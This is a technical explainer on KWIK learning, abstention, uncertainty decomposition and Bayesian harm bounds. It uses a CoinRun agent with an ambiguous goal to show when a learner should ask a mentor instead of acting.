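On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that a [1,1,1] edge has cost 3 and a [1,0,0] edge has cost 1. The weights [1,1,1] fit both observations exactly, and a standard regression could easily return them. Under these weights the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, so the agent takes it again. It never crosses an edge that would contradict its weights, so it keeps taking a path with a total cost of 13 instead of 12.

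A KWIK learner instead checks which costs follow from the data. The vector [0,1,1] equals [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, and the bottom path must cost 14. No combination of the observed vectors gives [0,0,1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for that edge. The agent provisionally assumes the edge is free and tries the top path. It finds that the edge does cost 0 and can now solve for all three weights.

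This linear-algebra check is equivalent to the disagreement test. The weights that fit the first trip are [1, *a*, 2 − *a*] for any number *a*. They all give [0,1,1] a cost of 2, but they give [0,0,1] a cost of 2 − *a*, which can be any number. Each ⊥ adds a vector that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. With *d* features, there can be at most *d* such vectors, so the KWIK bound is *d* even though the class of weightings is infinite.

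The agent in this example resolves its uncertainty by trying the unknown path, which is fine when the most it risks is a slightly worse trip. A system that defers would ask its mentor instead.

### Memorization, enumeration and union

The simplest KWIK algorithm, memorization, outputs ⊥ the first time it receives each input and outputs the recorded label afterwards. Its bound is |*X*|, the number of possible inputs, and it never generalizes.

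Enumeration applies the consistent selective strategy one input at a time. After each ⊥, the learner sees the label and discards every hypothesis that the label contradicts. This removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses.

Li and colleagues compare memorization and enumeration using a bar with *n* regulars. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and memorization may require a question about every one. There are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 questions.

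In the coin example, four hypotheses fit the two training episodes, so the bound is three questions. Enumeration needs only two, because asking about (1,0) and then (0,1) leaves only *c*, the coin. It needs two whatever the order of the inputs and whichever hypothesis is true, because the first label always eliminates two of the four. The learner asks nothing after that, however often somebody moves the coin.

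Storing every consistent hypothesis can take exponential memory, as Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. If an exact fitting procedure exists, fitting the data twice for each new input avoids this storage.

Some infinite classes also have small KWIK bounds. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the learner has to predict the distance from any input point on a plane to a hidden point. The first label places the hidden point on a circle around the first input. A second label gives another circle, which generally crosses the first at two points. The learner can't yet tell which of these is the hidden point, but it can already predict the distance for every input on the line through the first two inputs, because those inputs are equally far from both candidates. A third label, for an input off that line, identifies the hidden point, so the KWIK bound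 is 3.

A designer may not know what form the true hypothesis takes. The union algorithm handles this by running a separate KWIK learner for each of *k* hypothesis classes. It outputs ⊥ if any learner does or if their predictions differ, and it drops any learner whose prediction was wrong. Learner *i* outputs ⊥ at most *Bᵢ* times, and each disagreement removes at least one learner, so there can be at most *k* − 1 disagreements. The union algorithm therefore outputs ⊥ at most *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ + *k* − 1 times.

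Li and colleagues illustrate this with two learners, one that assumes the output is the distance from a hidden point on a line and another that assumes it is a linear function. Each has a bound of 2, so the union has a bound of 5. The input 2 has output 2, and the input 8 has output 4. For the input 1, the distance learner then predicts 3 and the linear learner predicts 5/3. The union algorithm returns ⊥ for the third time, receives the true output of 3, and drops the linear learner. If a designer can't decide between several kinds of goal, including another kind raises the bound on questions by only that kind's own bound plus one.

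### The price of never being wrong

A KWIK learner can't choose its inputs, so it may need far more questions than a learner that can. Suppose the true label is positive up to one of 1,000 possible thresholds. A learner that chose its own inputs could find the threshold in about ten questions by repeated halving. But an adversary can present inputs in increasing order, so that each label eliminates only one threshold and the learner needs 999 questions. An infinite set of thresholds has no finite KWIK bound, even though thresholds were the favourable case when the inputs were random.

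Larger gaps arise for conjunctions, rules of the form "A and B and C", which are a natural way to state the conditions an acceptable outcome must meet. Li and colleagues note that a mistake-bound learner can learn any conjunction of *n* Boolean variables with at most *n* + 1 mistakes. It starts with every possible condition and guesses "false" unless all of them hold. Whenever the right answer is "true", it deletes the conditions that the input violated. By contrast, a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to 2^(*n*/2).

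To see where that exponent comes from, divide the variables into *n*/2 pairs and consider only the 2^(*n*/2) conjunctions that require exactly one variable from each pair. For each conjunction, the adversary has an input on which only the required variables are true, so every other conjunction in the group is false. If the adversary shows these inputs one after another and the label is always "false", each label eliminates just one conjunction from the group. With 40 variables, the KWIK learner must say ⊥ more than a million times, while the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

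These limits matter for proposals to use KWIK learning in AI safety. *reliable prediction*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a system that predicts how a person would answer a question. The system might consult 100 prediction rules, called experts. If all the experts with a good record gave probabilities within ε of each other, it would answer. Otherwise it would ask the person. According to the page, it is hard to prove a KWIK bound for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

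### Buying fewer questions with a few mistakes

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum relax KWIK's ban on mistakes, allowing the learner up to *k* over the whole run. For *k* = 1, their method slightly modifies enumeration. The learner counts the consistent hypotheses that favour each label. If the minority has fewer than √|*H*| members, it predicts the majority label, and otherwise it outputs ⊥.

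Before the first mistake, each ⊥ eliminates at least √|*H*| hypotheses, because both sides had at least that many members. The learner can therefore output ⊥ at most √|*H*| times before a mistake. If it makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than √|*H*| hypotheses survive, and ordinary enumeration needs fewer than √|*H*| further questions. The total is at most 2√|*H*| questions. For a million hypotheses, permitting one mistake reduces the limit from 999,999 questions to 2,000. If each question took the mentor a minute, the limit would fall from almost two years of continuous work to 33 hours.

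For general *k*, the same argument applied repeatedly gives a limit of

(*k* + 1) × |*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1))

questions. With five mistakes allowed and a million hypotheses, this is 6 × 10 = 60. With 19 allowed, the learner needs no questions, because it can always follow the majority and each mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses.

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to go up floor by floor, just as enumeration may have to eliminate hypotheses one at a time. A second egg lets you skip floors, because you can still find the answer if the first one breaks. In a building with *n* floors, two eggs need about √(2*n*) drops, and the corresponding strategy for a learner allowed one mistake needs about √(2|*H*|) questions.

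The general algorithm has to count hypotheses, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for disjunctions, rules of the form "A or B or C". Suppose the rule lists features that make a situation dangerous. The learner sorts the *n* candidate features into "on the list", "not on the list" and "undecided". It answers "dangerous" if a listed feature is present and "safe" if all the features present are off the list. In the remaining cases:

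- If exactly one undecided feature is present, it says ⊥, and the label settles that feature.
- If two or more are present, it guesses "dangerous". If the guess is wrong, none of those features belongs on the list.

Each question settles one feature and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes *M* mistakes asks at most *n* − 2*M* questions. Every mistake is also a false alarm, the less harmful kind here. The general algorithm does not favor false alarms. Its bound counts all mistakes equally, and an adversary can make the one permitted mistake happen where it does the most damage.

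The trade also requires the learner to find out when it is wrong. Sayedi and colleagues' learner sees the true label after every round, whereas Li and colleagues' learner sees it only after answering ⊥. If nobody notices a wrong action in deployment, the learner keeps the mistaken majority of hypotheses and can repeat the error indefinitely.

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study nearly the opposite of the KWIK setting, in which the learner sees the label only if it answers. If it abstains, it incurs a fixed loss *c* between 0 and 1 and learns nothing about the label, as when a system declines a request and nobody follows up. They measure regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best of *K* experts in hindsight. One of their algorithms keeps the expected regret over *T* rounds below √(2(*c*² + 1) *T* log *K*). With 100 experts, 10,000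 rounds and *c* = 0.1, this is about 305. The guarantee allows the number of mistakes to keep growing with time, so it is much weaker than a KWIK bound, which depends on a mentor who answers every question.

### The exact price for a given class

Bounds that depend only on the number of hypotheses can be far too high. For the class of all 16 functions of two yes/no features, the bound |*H*| − 1 is 15, but there are only four possible inputs to ask about. In 2008, Li and colleagues left open whether a KWIK bound could be derived from some "dimension" of the class. Zhang and Chaudhuri gave such a dimension for yes/no labels in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016).

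The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that has to answer every time. The extended version lets the learner answer ⊥ and gives it a budget of *k* mistakes. It equals the largest total of mistakes and ⊥ answers that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that stays within the budget. With *k* = 0, the total includes only ⊥ answers, so the dimension equals the best KWIK bound.

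For a finite class, it can be computed by working backwards through the game. If only one hypothesis is left, the dimension is 0. Otherwise, for each disputed input, the learner has up to three options:

- Answer "yes". In the worst case the label is "no", and the game continues with the hypotheses that predicted "no" and a budget of *k* − 1.
- Answer "no". The same happens with the labels reversed.
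- Say ⊥. The adversary picks whichever label leads to the longer game, and the budget remains *k*.

The learner takes the option with the smallest remaining total, and the adversary picks the input that makes this total largest. The dimension is that total plus 1 for the current round. If the budget is zero, the learner can only choose ⊥. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this strategy is optimal for the learner, and their version of the algorithm also covers infinite classes.

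In the coin example the dimension is 2 for every *k*. Permitting mistakes therefore doesn't shorten the game, and a guess can only replace a question. For a million thresholds, permitting mistakes helps enormously:

| Mistakes allowed | Sayedi and colleagues' limit on questions | Best possible limit on questions plus mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
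| 5 | 60 | 31 |

The last column gives the largest number *t* for which there are at most |*H*| ways to choose *k* + 1 or fewer items from *t*. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that no finite class *H* has a larger dimension, and that thresholds reach this bound. A learner with a million hypotheses of any kind and five permitted mistakes can therefore keep its questions and mistakes to 31 in total.

They also calculate the dimension for rules that output "yes" on all but at most *l* of infinitely many possible inputs. The dimension is *l* if the learner may make at least *l* mistakes, and infinite if it may make fewer. So if a goal could have up to three exceptions anywhere, the learner must be allowed either three mistakes or an unlimited number of questions.

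### When the true hypothesis is missing

All these guarantees against wrong answers assume realizability. Li and colleagues require the limit on ⊥ answers to hold even without it, but then the other answers need not be accurate.

With yes/no labels, enumeration can't detect the problem from the answers to its questions. It asks only when some hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no", so either label is consistent with at least one of them. Where all the hypotheses make the same wrong prediction, the learner gives that answer and never sees the label. In the earlier example, where the class contains only *w* and *c* AND *w*, the protocol would never correct the learner's mistake about a coin away from the wall. The safety risk depends on how likely a designer is to leave out the true goal.

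How to adapt KWIK to this case was another of the 2008 open problems. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) partly solve it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by redefining the task so that the class only has to approximate the truth, with some nonzero error. They show that an efficient learner in this "agnostic" sense still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

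Zhang and Chaudhuri assume instead that the truth matches some hypothesis in the class except on at most *l* inputs. Their lower bound shows that, even when the class has only one member, an adversary can force a learner allowed fewer than *l* mistakes to output ⊥ any number of times, because any new input might be an exception. A strict KWIK learner, which may make no mistakes, therefore has no finite bound on its ⊥ outputs once a single exception is possible.

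A learner with a mistake budget *k* of at least *l* can do better. For a finite class, its mistakes and questions together number at most

*e*(*k* + 1) × |*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1 − *l*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. With a million hypotheses, two possible exceptions and seven permitted mistakes, this comes to about 217. For infinite classes with Littlestone dimension *d*, the corresponding guarantee requires a budget of at least *l* + *d* mistakes.

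Two more questions from 2008 have only partial answers. The first is whether selective sampling algorithms, which request labels at random with a changing probability, can be modified to meet the KWIK criteria. Work on selective sampling from 2009 nearly achieved this for linear functions with noisy labels. Balsubramani reports that it reached a bound of roughly *d*/ε² for *d* features, but only against an adversary that can't adapt its inputs to the learner's behaviour. The second is whether there is a general way to convert a KWIK learner for exact labels into one for noisy labels. Researchers have found noisy versions for particular classes, but the bounds can be much larger. For linear functions and a fully adaptive adversary, the bound rises from *d* to roughly *d*³/ε⁴.

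## Telling label noise apart from disagreement between hypotheses

The consistent selective strategy and KWIK enumeration both discard a hypothesis as soon as one label contradicts it, so a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true goal. Noise also adds uncertainty that doesn't come from disagreement between hypotheses and that the mentor's answers may not remove.

Two different kinds of episode can lead a learner to an average prediction of 0.5. In the first, the agent touches the coin away from the wall, which is the input (1,0) from the coin example. Two of the four consistent hypotheses predict a reward with certainty, and the other two predict none. In the second, the designers have added a mystery box that gives a reward at random half the time, and every hypothesis predicts a reward from the box with probability 0.5.

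One answer from the mentor settles the episode with the coin. If the learner asks about the box and is told "reward", it learns nothing, because every hypothesis gave that answer the same probability. Its prediction for the next box would still be 0.5 after a thousand more answers.

The uncertainty about the box is *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and the uncertainty about the coin is *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a method that calibrates the two separately, compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to diagnose, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

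A builder should send the coin question to the mentor. Deferring on the box helps only if the mentor can see something that the learner can't. Otherwise the builder has to bet, fall back on a safe default, or measure more about the situation. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example where measuring more could help. Routine cancer tests cover only the most common gene mutations, so the outcome can look random for patients whose cancer has other causes. Identifying these patients would justify testing more genes, whereas collecting more records from the same tests wouldn't help them.

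### Chow's rule

If the probabilities are known, the learner can decide whether to abstain by comparing expected losses. The standard rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose 1957 paper Zhang and colleagues cite as the classic work on selective prediction. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for abstaining. If the most probable label has probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the learner should abstain when 1 − *p* > *c*. With *c* = 0.1, it answers only when *p* is at least 0.9. If there are only two labels and *c* is above 0.5, it never abstains.

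Chow's rule uses only the average prediction, so it treats the coin and the box alike, which is reasonable for a single decision. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. The source does matter if the agent can learn from the answer. Suppose each kind of episode occurs 1,000 times and *c* = 0.1. Abstaining on the box every time gives a total loss of 100. Abstaining on the coin gives a loss of only 0.1, because the first answer determines the rest.

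The rule also depends on the probabilities being right. A learner that started out nearly certain that the goal was to reach the wall might assign a probability of 0.95 to "no reward" for the moved coin, and would then answer without asking.

Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which some inputs have informative labels and others have labels close to coin flips, with nothing to mark which is which. They train a predictor, and then a selector that decides when to use it. The selector's loss is β for each wrong prediction it accepts and 1 for each correct prediction it rejects. If the predictor errs on a kind of input with probability *e*, the expected loss is β*e* for accepting and 1 − *e* for rejecting, so the selector should accept when *e* < 1/(1 + β). They suggest β = 3, which gives a cutoff of 25%, the same as Chow's rule with *c* = 0.25.

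One experiment mixed pictures of clothes with pictures of handwritten digits and gave the digits noisier labels. Even when the two groups' noise levels were closest, the paper's method ranked the clothes above the digits with an average precision of 1.000, compared with 0.915 for ranking by an ordinary classifier's confidence. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary confidence did about as well as the paper's method.

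A selector like this learns what to reject from the predictor's mistakes on the training data. An agent that heads for the wall predicts every CoinRun training label correctly, so the selector would have no mistakes to learn from.

### The entropy decomposition

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to use entropy. For a yes/no label with probability *p*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

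which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0 when the label is certain. The total uncertainty about an input is then the sum of two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each hypothesis's prediction) + I(label; hypothesis).

Both averages use posterior weights, the probabilities that a Bayesian learner gives the hypotheses after seeing the data. The first part is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. The second is the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis, which is how much the learner expects to learn from the label about which hypothesis is true.

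With equal weights on the hypotheses, the examples come out as follows:

| Input | Predictions | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery box | all 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Coin away from the wall | half 0, half 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The same coin, with a mentor who errs 10% of the time | half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) makes the same split using variance. The total variance is 0.25 for all three inputs, and the part due to disagreement is 0, 0.25 and 0.16 respectively.

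Mutual information can be positive but small. If hypotheses with 99% of the weight predict "reward" and the rest predict "no reward", the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The input is still in the disagreement region, and the true hypothesis may be one of those with the remaining 1% of the weight.

### How noise raises the KWIK bounds

When labels are noisy, Li and colleagues require the KWIK learner to predict the probability of a label to within ε of its true value. A learner that has seen enough boxes can therefore answer "0.5" and stop asking.

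Estimating one unknown probability takes

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

observations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185. If the learner could observe the probability itself, one observation would be enough. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to about 18,400.

Eliminating a wrong hypothesis also takes longer. The noisy version of Li and colleagues' union algorithm can't drop a learner after one wrong prediction. Instead, each time two learners' predictions differ by more than ε, it requests a label and updates each learner's total squared error. After enough of these disagreements, it keeps the learner with the smaller total. For the same ε and δ, this takes about 3,300 disagreements, because the two predictions might be barely more than 0.1 apart. If they are always 0.1 and 0.9, the same inequality requires only about 52.

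For linear functions, noise raises the bound on the number of questions from *d* to roughly *d*³/ε⁴. In the route-finding problem, this raises the limit from three questions to 270,000 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

All these numbers depend on the noise averaging out. If a mentor makes the same mistake every time the question comes up, more answers only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

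### Matching the best hypothesis

In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener adapt the consistent selective strategy to noisy labels. They call the setting "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any hypothesis in the class is perfect. Since no rule can avoid errors on random labels, they aim to do as well as the best hypothesis in the class wherever the learner answers. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, develop the method further:

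1. Find the hypothesis with the fewest training errors.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose training error rate is within a set margin of that one's.
3. Answer where all the hypotheses in this low-error set agree, and abstain elsewhere.

The best hypothesis may not have the lowest training error, but with high probability it comes close enough to be in the set. When it is, the learner gives the same answer as the best hypothesis wherever it answers. For *n* examples and a class of VC dimension *d*, the margin is

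4√((2*d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + ln(8/δ)) / *n*).

For a threshold between 0 and 1, with evenly spread inputs and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 60 percentage points after 1,000 examples. If the true threshold is in the middle, every threshold qualifies and the learner never answers. With 100,000 examples the margin is about 7 points, and the learner abstains on roughly 14% of inputs even if the labels are free of noise. Requiring exact consistency on the same noise-free data would leave about 0.002% of inputs in dispute. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, misplacing the threshold adds less to the error rate, so more thresholds qualify and the learner abstains on about 24% of inputs.

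Agreement within the low-error set doesn't mean the label is predictable. If all the classifiers in the set label the mystery box "reward", the learner gives that answer and, like the best hypothesis, is wrong half the time. A builder who wants to avoid such errors also needs Chow's rule.

When labels are noisy, a learner can still decide whether to abstain on an input by fitting the data twice. El-Yaniv and Wiener fit it once normally and once with the input forced to take the opposite of the label the first fit predicts. They call the increase in training error the *disbelief index*. If the increase is small, the opposite label fits almost as well, so the learner should abstain.

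The experiments compared an approximate version of the method with abstaining near the decision boundary, using six medical data sets with 100 training examples each. The disbelief index gave a better trade-off between errors and coverage on five of them and made no clear difference on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the boundary method could not bring the error rate below 8% at any coverage, while the disbelief index reduced it towards zero as coverage fell. These tests ranked inputs by the index instead of applying the theoretical margin, so the margin's guarantee doesn't apply to the results.

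### Criticism of the two-way split

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. The expected entropy in the decomposition is only the model's current estimate of that last quantity, and the estimate can be poor.

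Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data will remove, as a coin with an unknown bias shows. If a learner considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, its total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits is mutual information between the toss and the bias. Enough tosses will remove nearly all of the 1 bit if the coin always lands heads, but none of it if the coin is fair.

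Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which data from a specified source should lower that loss. If the learner has to guess and a wrong guess has a loss of 1, its uncertainty is 0.5 for both the coin and the box. One answer from the mentor lowers the uncertainty about the coin to 0 but leaves the uncertainty about the box at 0.5. Training on more of the original levels would not lower either one.

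Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalizes this dependence on the source of the data as a theorem. Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young constructs a case where the definition and the measure conflict. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label of one input, but all the training data come from another input whose labels don't depend on the bit. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however much training data is collected, but a single label from the first input would reduce it to zero.

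CoinRun has the same structure. Even 100,000 training levels can't show whether the goal is to reach the coin or the wall, but one level with the coin elsewhere can. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only *different* data would remove. If a system reports a single number for both, its builders may collect more of the wrong data.

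Even a small share η of informative inputs in the training data helps, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples to benefit. Asking a mentor directly about an informative input is much faster, even if the mentor is unreliable. If the mentor errs 10% of the time, Young's bound implies that ten questions reduce the mutual information in the table from 0.53 bits to less than 0.01 on average. The learner needs far fewer than 185 questions because it only has to choose between two known probabilities.

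Despite these criticisms, the two-way split is still common, for example in *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty. Many systems estimate the epistemic part from the disagreement among several trained networks, but Young shows that this disagreement can almost vanish while the true uncertainty stays the same.

### Measuring the split with pairs of answers

Another approach is to collect two independent labels for each training input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's label per scan, both cases produce equal numbers of "yes" and "no". With two, the ambiguous scans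 produce all four combinations equally often, while the clear ones produce only "yes, yes" and "no, no".

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict both answers and let it see the first before it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help. Their measure for an answer *y* is

P(first is *y*) × [P(second is *y*, given that the first is) − P(first is *y*)].

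For the ambiguous scans this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for the clear ones it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. These values match the disagreement part of the variance for the box and the coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, the measure equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one.

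They tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. The better of their two pair models estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated 0.014 when its actual error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair model estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

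They also trained a model to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Simple imitation would sometimes lead the model over the patch. When the patch was hidden, the pair-based test rejected every path across the lake and kept only paths around it.

Some data can't come in pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once. The guarantees also hold only on average, over inputs like those in the training set. In CoinRun, two labels for the same training level would always match, and we would learn nothing from them about a level where the coin has moved. Even with paired labels to measure noise on familiar inputs, we still have to compare hypotheses on unfamiliar inputs to find an ambiguous goal.

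### When labellers disagree about the goal

Suppose ten people judge an episode in which the agent touched the coin away from the wall, and five of them say "reward". They may all be guessing, or five may want the agent to collect the coin while the other five want it to reach the wall. Asking each person again, without reminding them of their first answer, would help tell these cases apart. People who guess will contradict themselves about half the time, while people with settled views will repeat their answers.

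Averaging more answers helps correct careless labelling. If people want different things, averaging only shows how many people want each thing, and someone still has to decide whose goal the system should pursue. Johnson and colleagues' image experiment treats the share of people who choose each label as the correct answer, so differences between people count as noise. A system that used this approach for goals, and deferred only when its epistemic uncertainty was high, would stop deferring once it was sure that people were evenly split.

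Labels can also fit more than one goal when all the labellers agree. All ten people would say "reward" for every training level in which the agent reached both the coin and the wall. The measured noise would be zero, but the labels would fit both goals. Perfect agreement is therefore no evidence that the labels identify a single goal, because whether they do depends on which episodes the labellers saw.

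## Choosing how much agreement to require before acting

When the training labels fit several goals, the learner has to decide how far those goals must agree before it acts. There are three main rules:

- Under unanimity, the learner acts only where every consistent hypothesis gives the same answer.
- Under a weight threshold, it acts where hypotheses with enough of the posterior weight, say 90%, give the same answer.
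- Under a plausibility cut-off, it sets aside hypotheses with very little weight and acts where the rest are unanimous.

Suppose that after the two training episodes in the coin example, the learner gives weight 0.90 to *w* (reach the wall), 0.06 to *c* (touch the coin), 0.03 to *c* OR *w*, and 0.01 to *c* AND *w*. If it touches the coin without reaching the wall, hypotheses with a total weight of 0.91 predict "no reward". If it reaches the wall without touching the coin, hypotheses with a total weight of 0.93 predict "reward".

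| Rule | Coin only (1,0) | Wall only (0,1) | Wrong answers if the designers meant the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | ask | ask | 0 |
| 90% weight threshold | "no reward" | "reward" | 2 |
| Cut-off at a weight of 0.05 | ask | ask | 0 |
| Cut-off at a weight of 0.10 | "no reward" | "reward" | 2 |

A learner that requires unanimity asks two questions and then knows the goal. Under the 90% rule it never asks, so if the designers meant the coin, it repeats both errors until somebody notices. Even by the learner's own weights, the expected number of errors is 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16 for each pair of disputed episodes. If a question is as bad as an error, asking is better when at least 13 such pairs are still to come.

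### What the weights measure

The training data contributed nothing to the wall's lead over the coin, even though a weight of 0.90 looks like strong evidence for the wall. All four hypotheses predicted every training label with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratios between their weights unchanged. The wall was already 15 times as probable as the coin before training, and more levels of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio.

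The ratio comes from the prior, the weights the learner started with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals, favours theories that fit the data and are simple, for example because they have short descriptions. In the usual version of this preference, each extra bit of description halves the prior weight. A wall goal that takes four fewer bits to describe than the coin goal therefore starts out 16 times as probable, which is how a simple wrong goal can outweigh the right one under a weight threshold.

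Requiring unanimity avoids this problem because it ignores the weights. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies unanimity to translating sentences into logical formulas, and gives a way to check agreement among infinitely many consistent models by comparing two of them.

A learner that requires unanimity ignores the hypotheses' weights, so one odd hypothesis can make it ask a question. "Touch the coin, except in levels with exactly seven enemies" fits the data if no training level had seven enemies. Even if that hypothesis has a weight of one in a billion, the learner has to ask when it first meets such a level.

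The other two rules, the threshold and the cut-off, differ in how they treat odd hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a weight of 0.0001. If each one rules out a different action, they can trigger 1,000 questions under unanimity but none under a 95% threshold or a cut-off at 0.05. If they all rule out the same action, their combined weight is 0.1, so the threshold makes the learner ask. The cut-off doesn't, because it applies to each hypothesis separately.

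A learner that uses a cut-off should keep the hypotheses it sets aside. Suppose *c* OR *w* starts with a weight below the cut-off of 0.05. If the mentor then says that the coin without the wall earns a reward, only *c* and *c* OR *w* are left, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. A learner that had deleted *c* OR *w* would stop asking the mentor too early.

### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

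Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how low the cut-off has to be. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the harm an action would do, the other estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the committee can then leave out members whose theories have too little posterior weight.

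In the coin example, let "harm" mean that an episode ends without the outcome the designers wanted, and suppose the agent proposes to run past the coin to the wall. The probability of harm is 0 under *w* and under *c* OR *w*, and 1 under *c* and under *c* AND *w*. The weighted average is 0.07, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated probability of harm above 10% would allow this one. The worst case among the four hypotheses is 1, so a guardrail that used it would block the action.

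One of the paper's bounds assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After some finite number of examples, this hypothesis predicts at least the true harm. This is because the true hypothesis eventually has more weight than any other, so another hypothesis can match its product only by predicting more harm.

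That argument requires every pair of hypotheses to make different predictions about the training data. Ambiguous goals violate this condition, since the wall and coin hypotheses predict the same training episodes and their relative probability never changes. The product rule can then fail. In the example it picks the coin, with a product of 0.06 × 1 = 0.06. But if the wall hypothesis gave the action a 7% chance of harm, its product would be 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063. The rule would then pick the wall and report a 7% chance of harm, even though the chance is 100% if the coin is the goal.

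Another bound drops both assumptions, so the data may depend on the agent's own actions, and two hypotheses may make identical predictions. It uses a relative cut-off α. The learner ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If

α < δ × P(true hypothesis),

where P is the prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set forever. The highest harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set is then never below the true harm.

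The proof limits how far unlucky data can lower the weight of the true hypothesis. When that hypothesis generates the data, the inverse of its weight does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to the price of a share that gives no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues also construct a case in which the weight falls almost that far with probability δ and never recovers, so the limit can't be much tighter in general.

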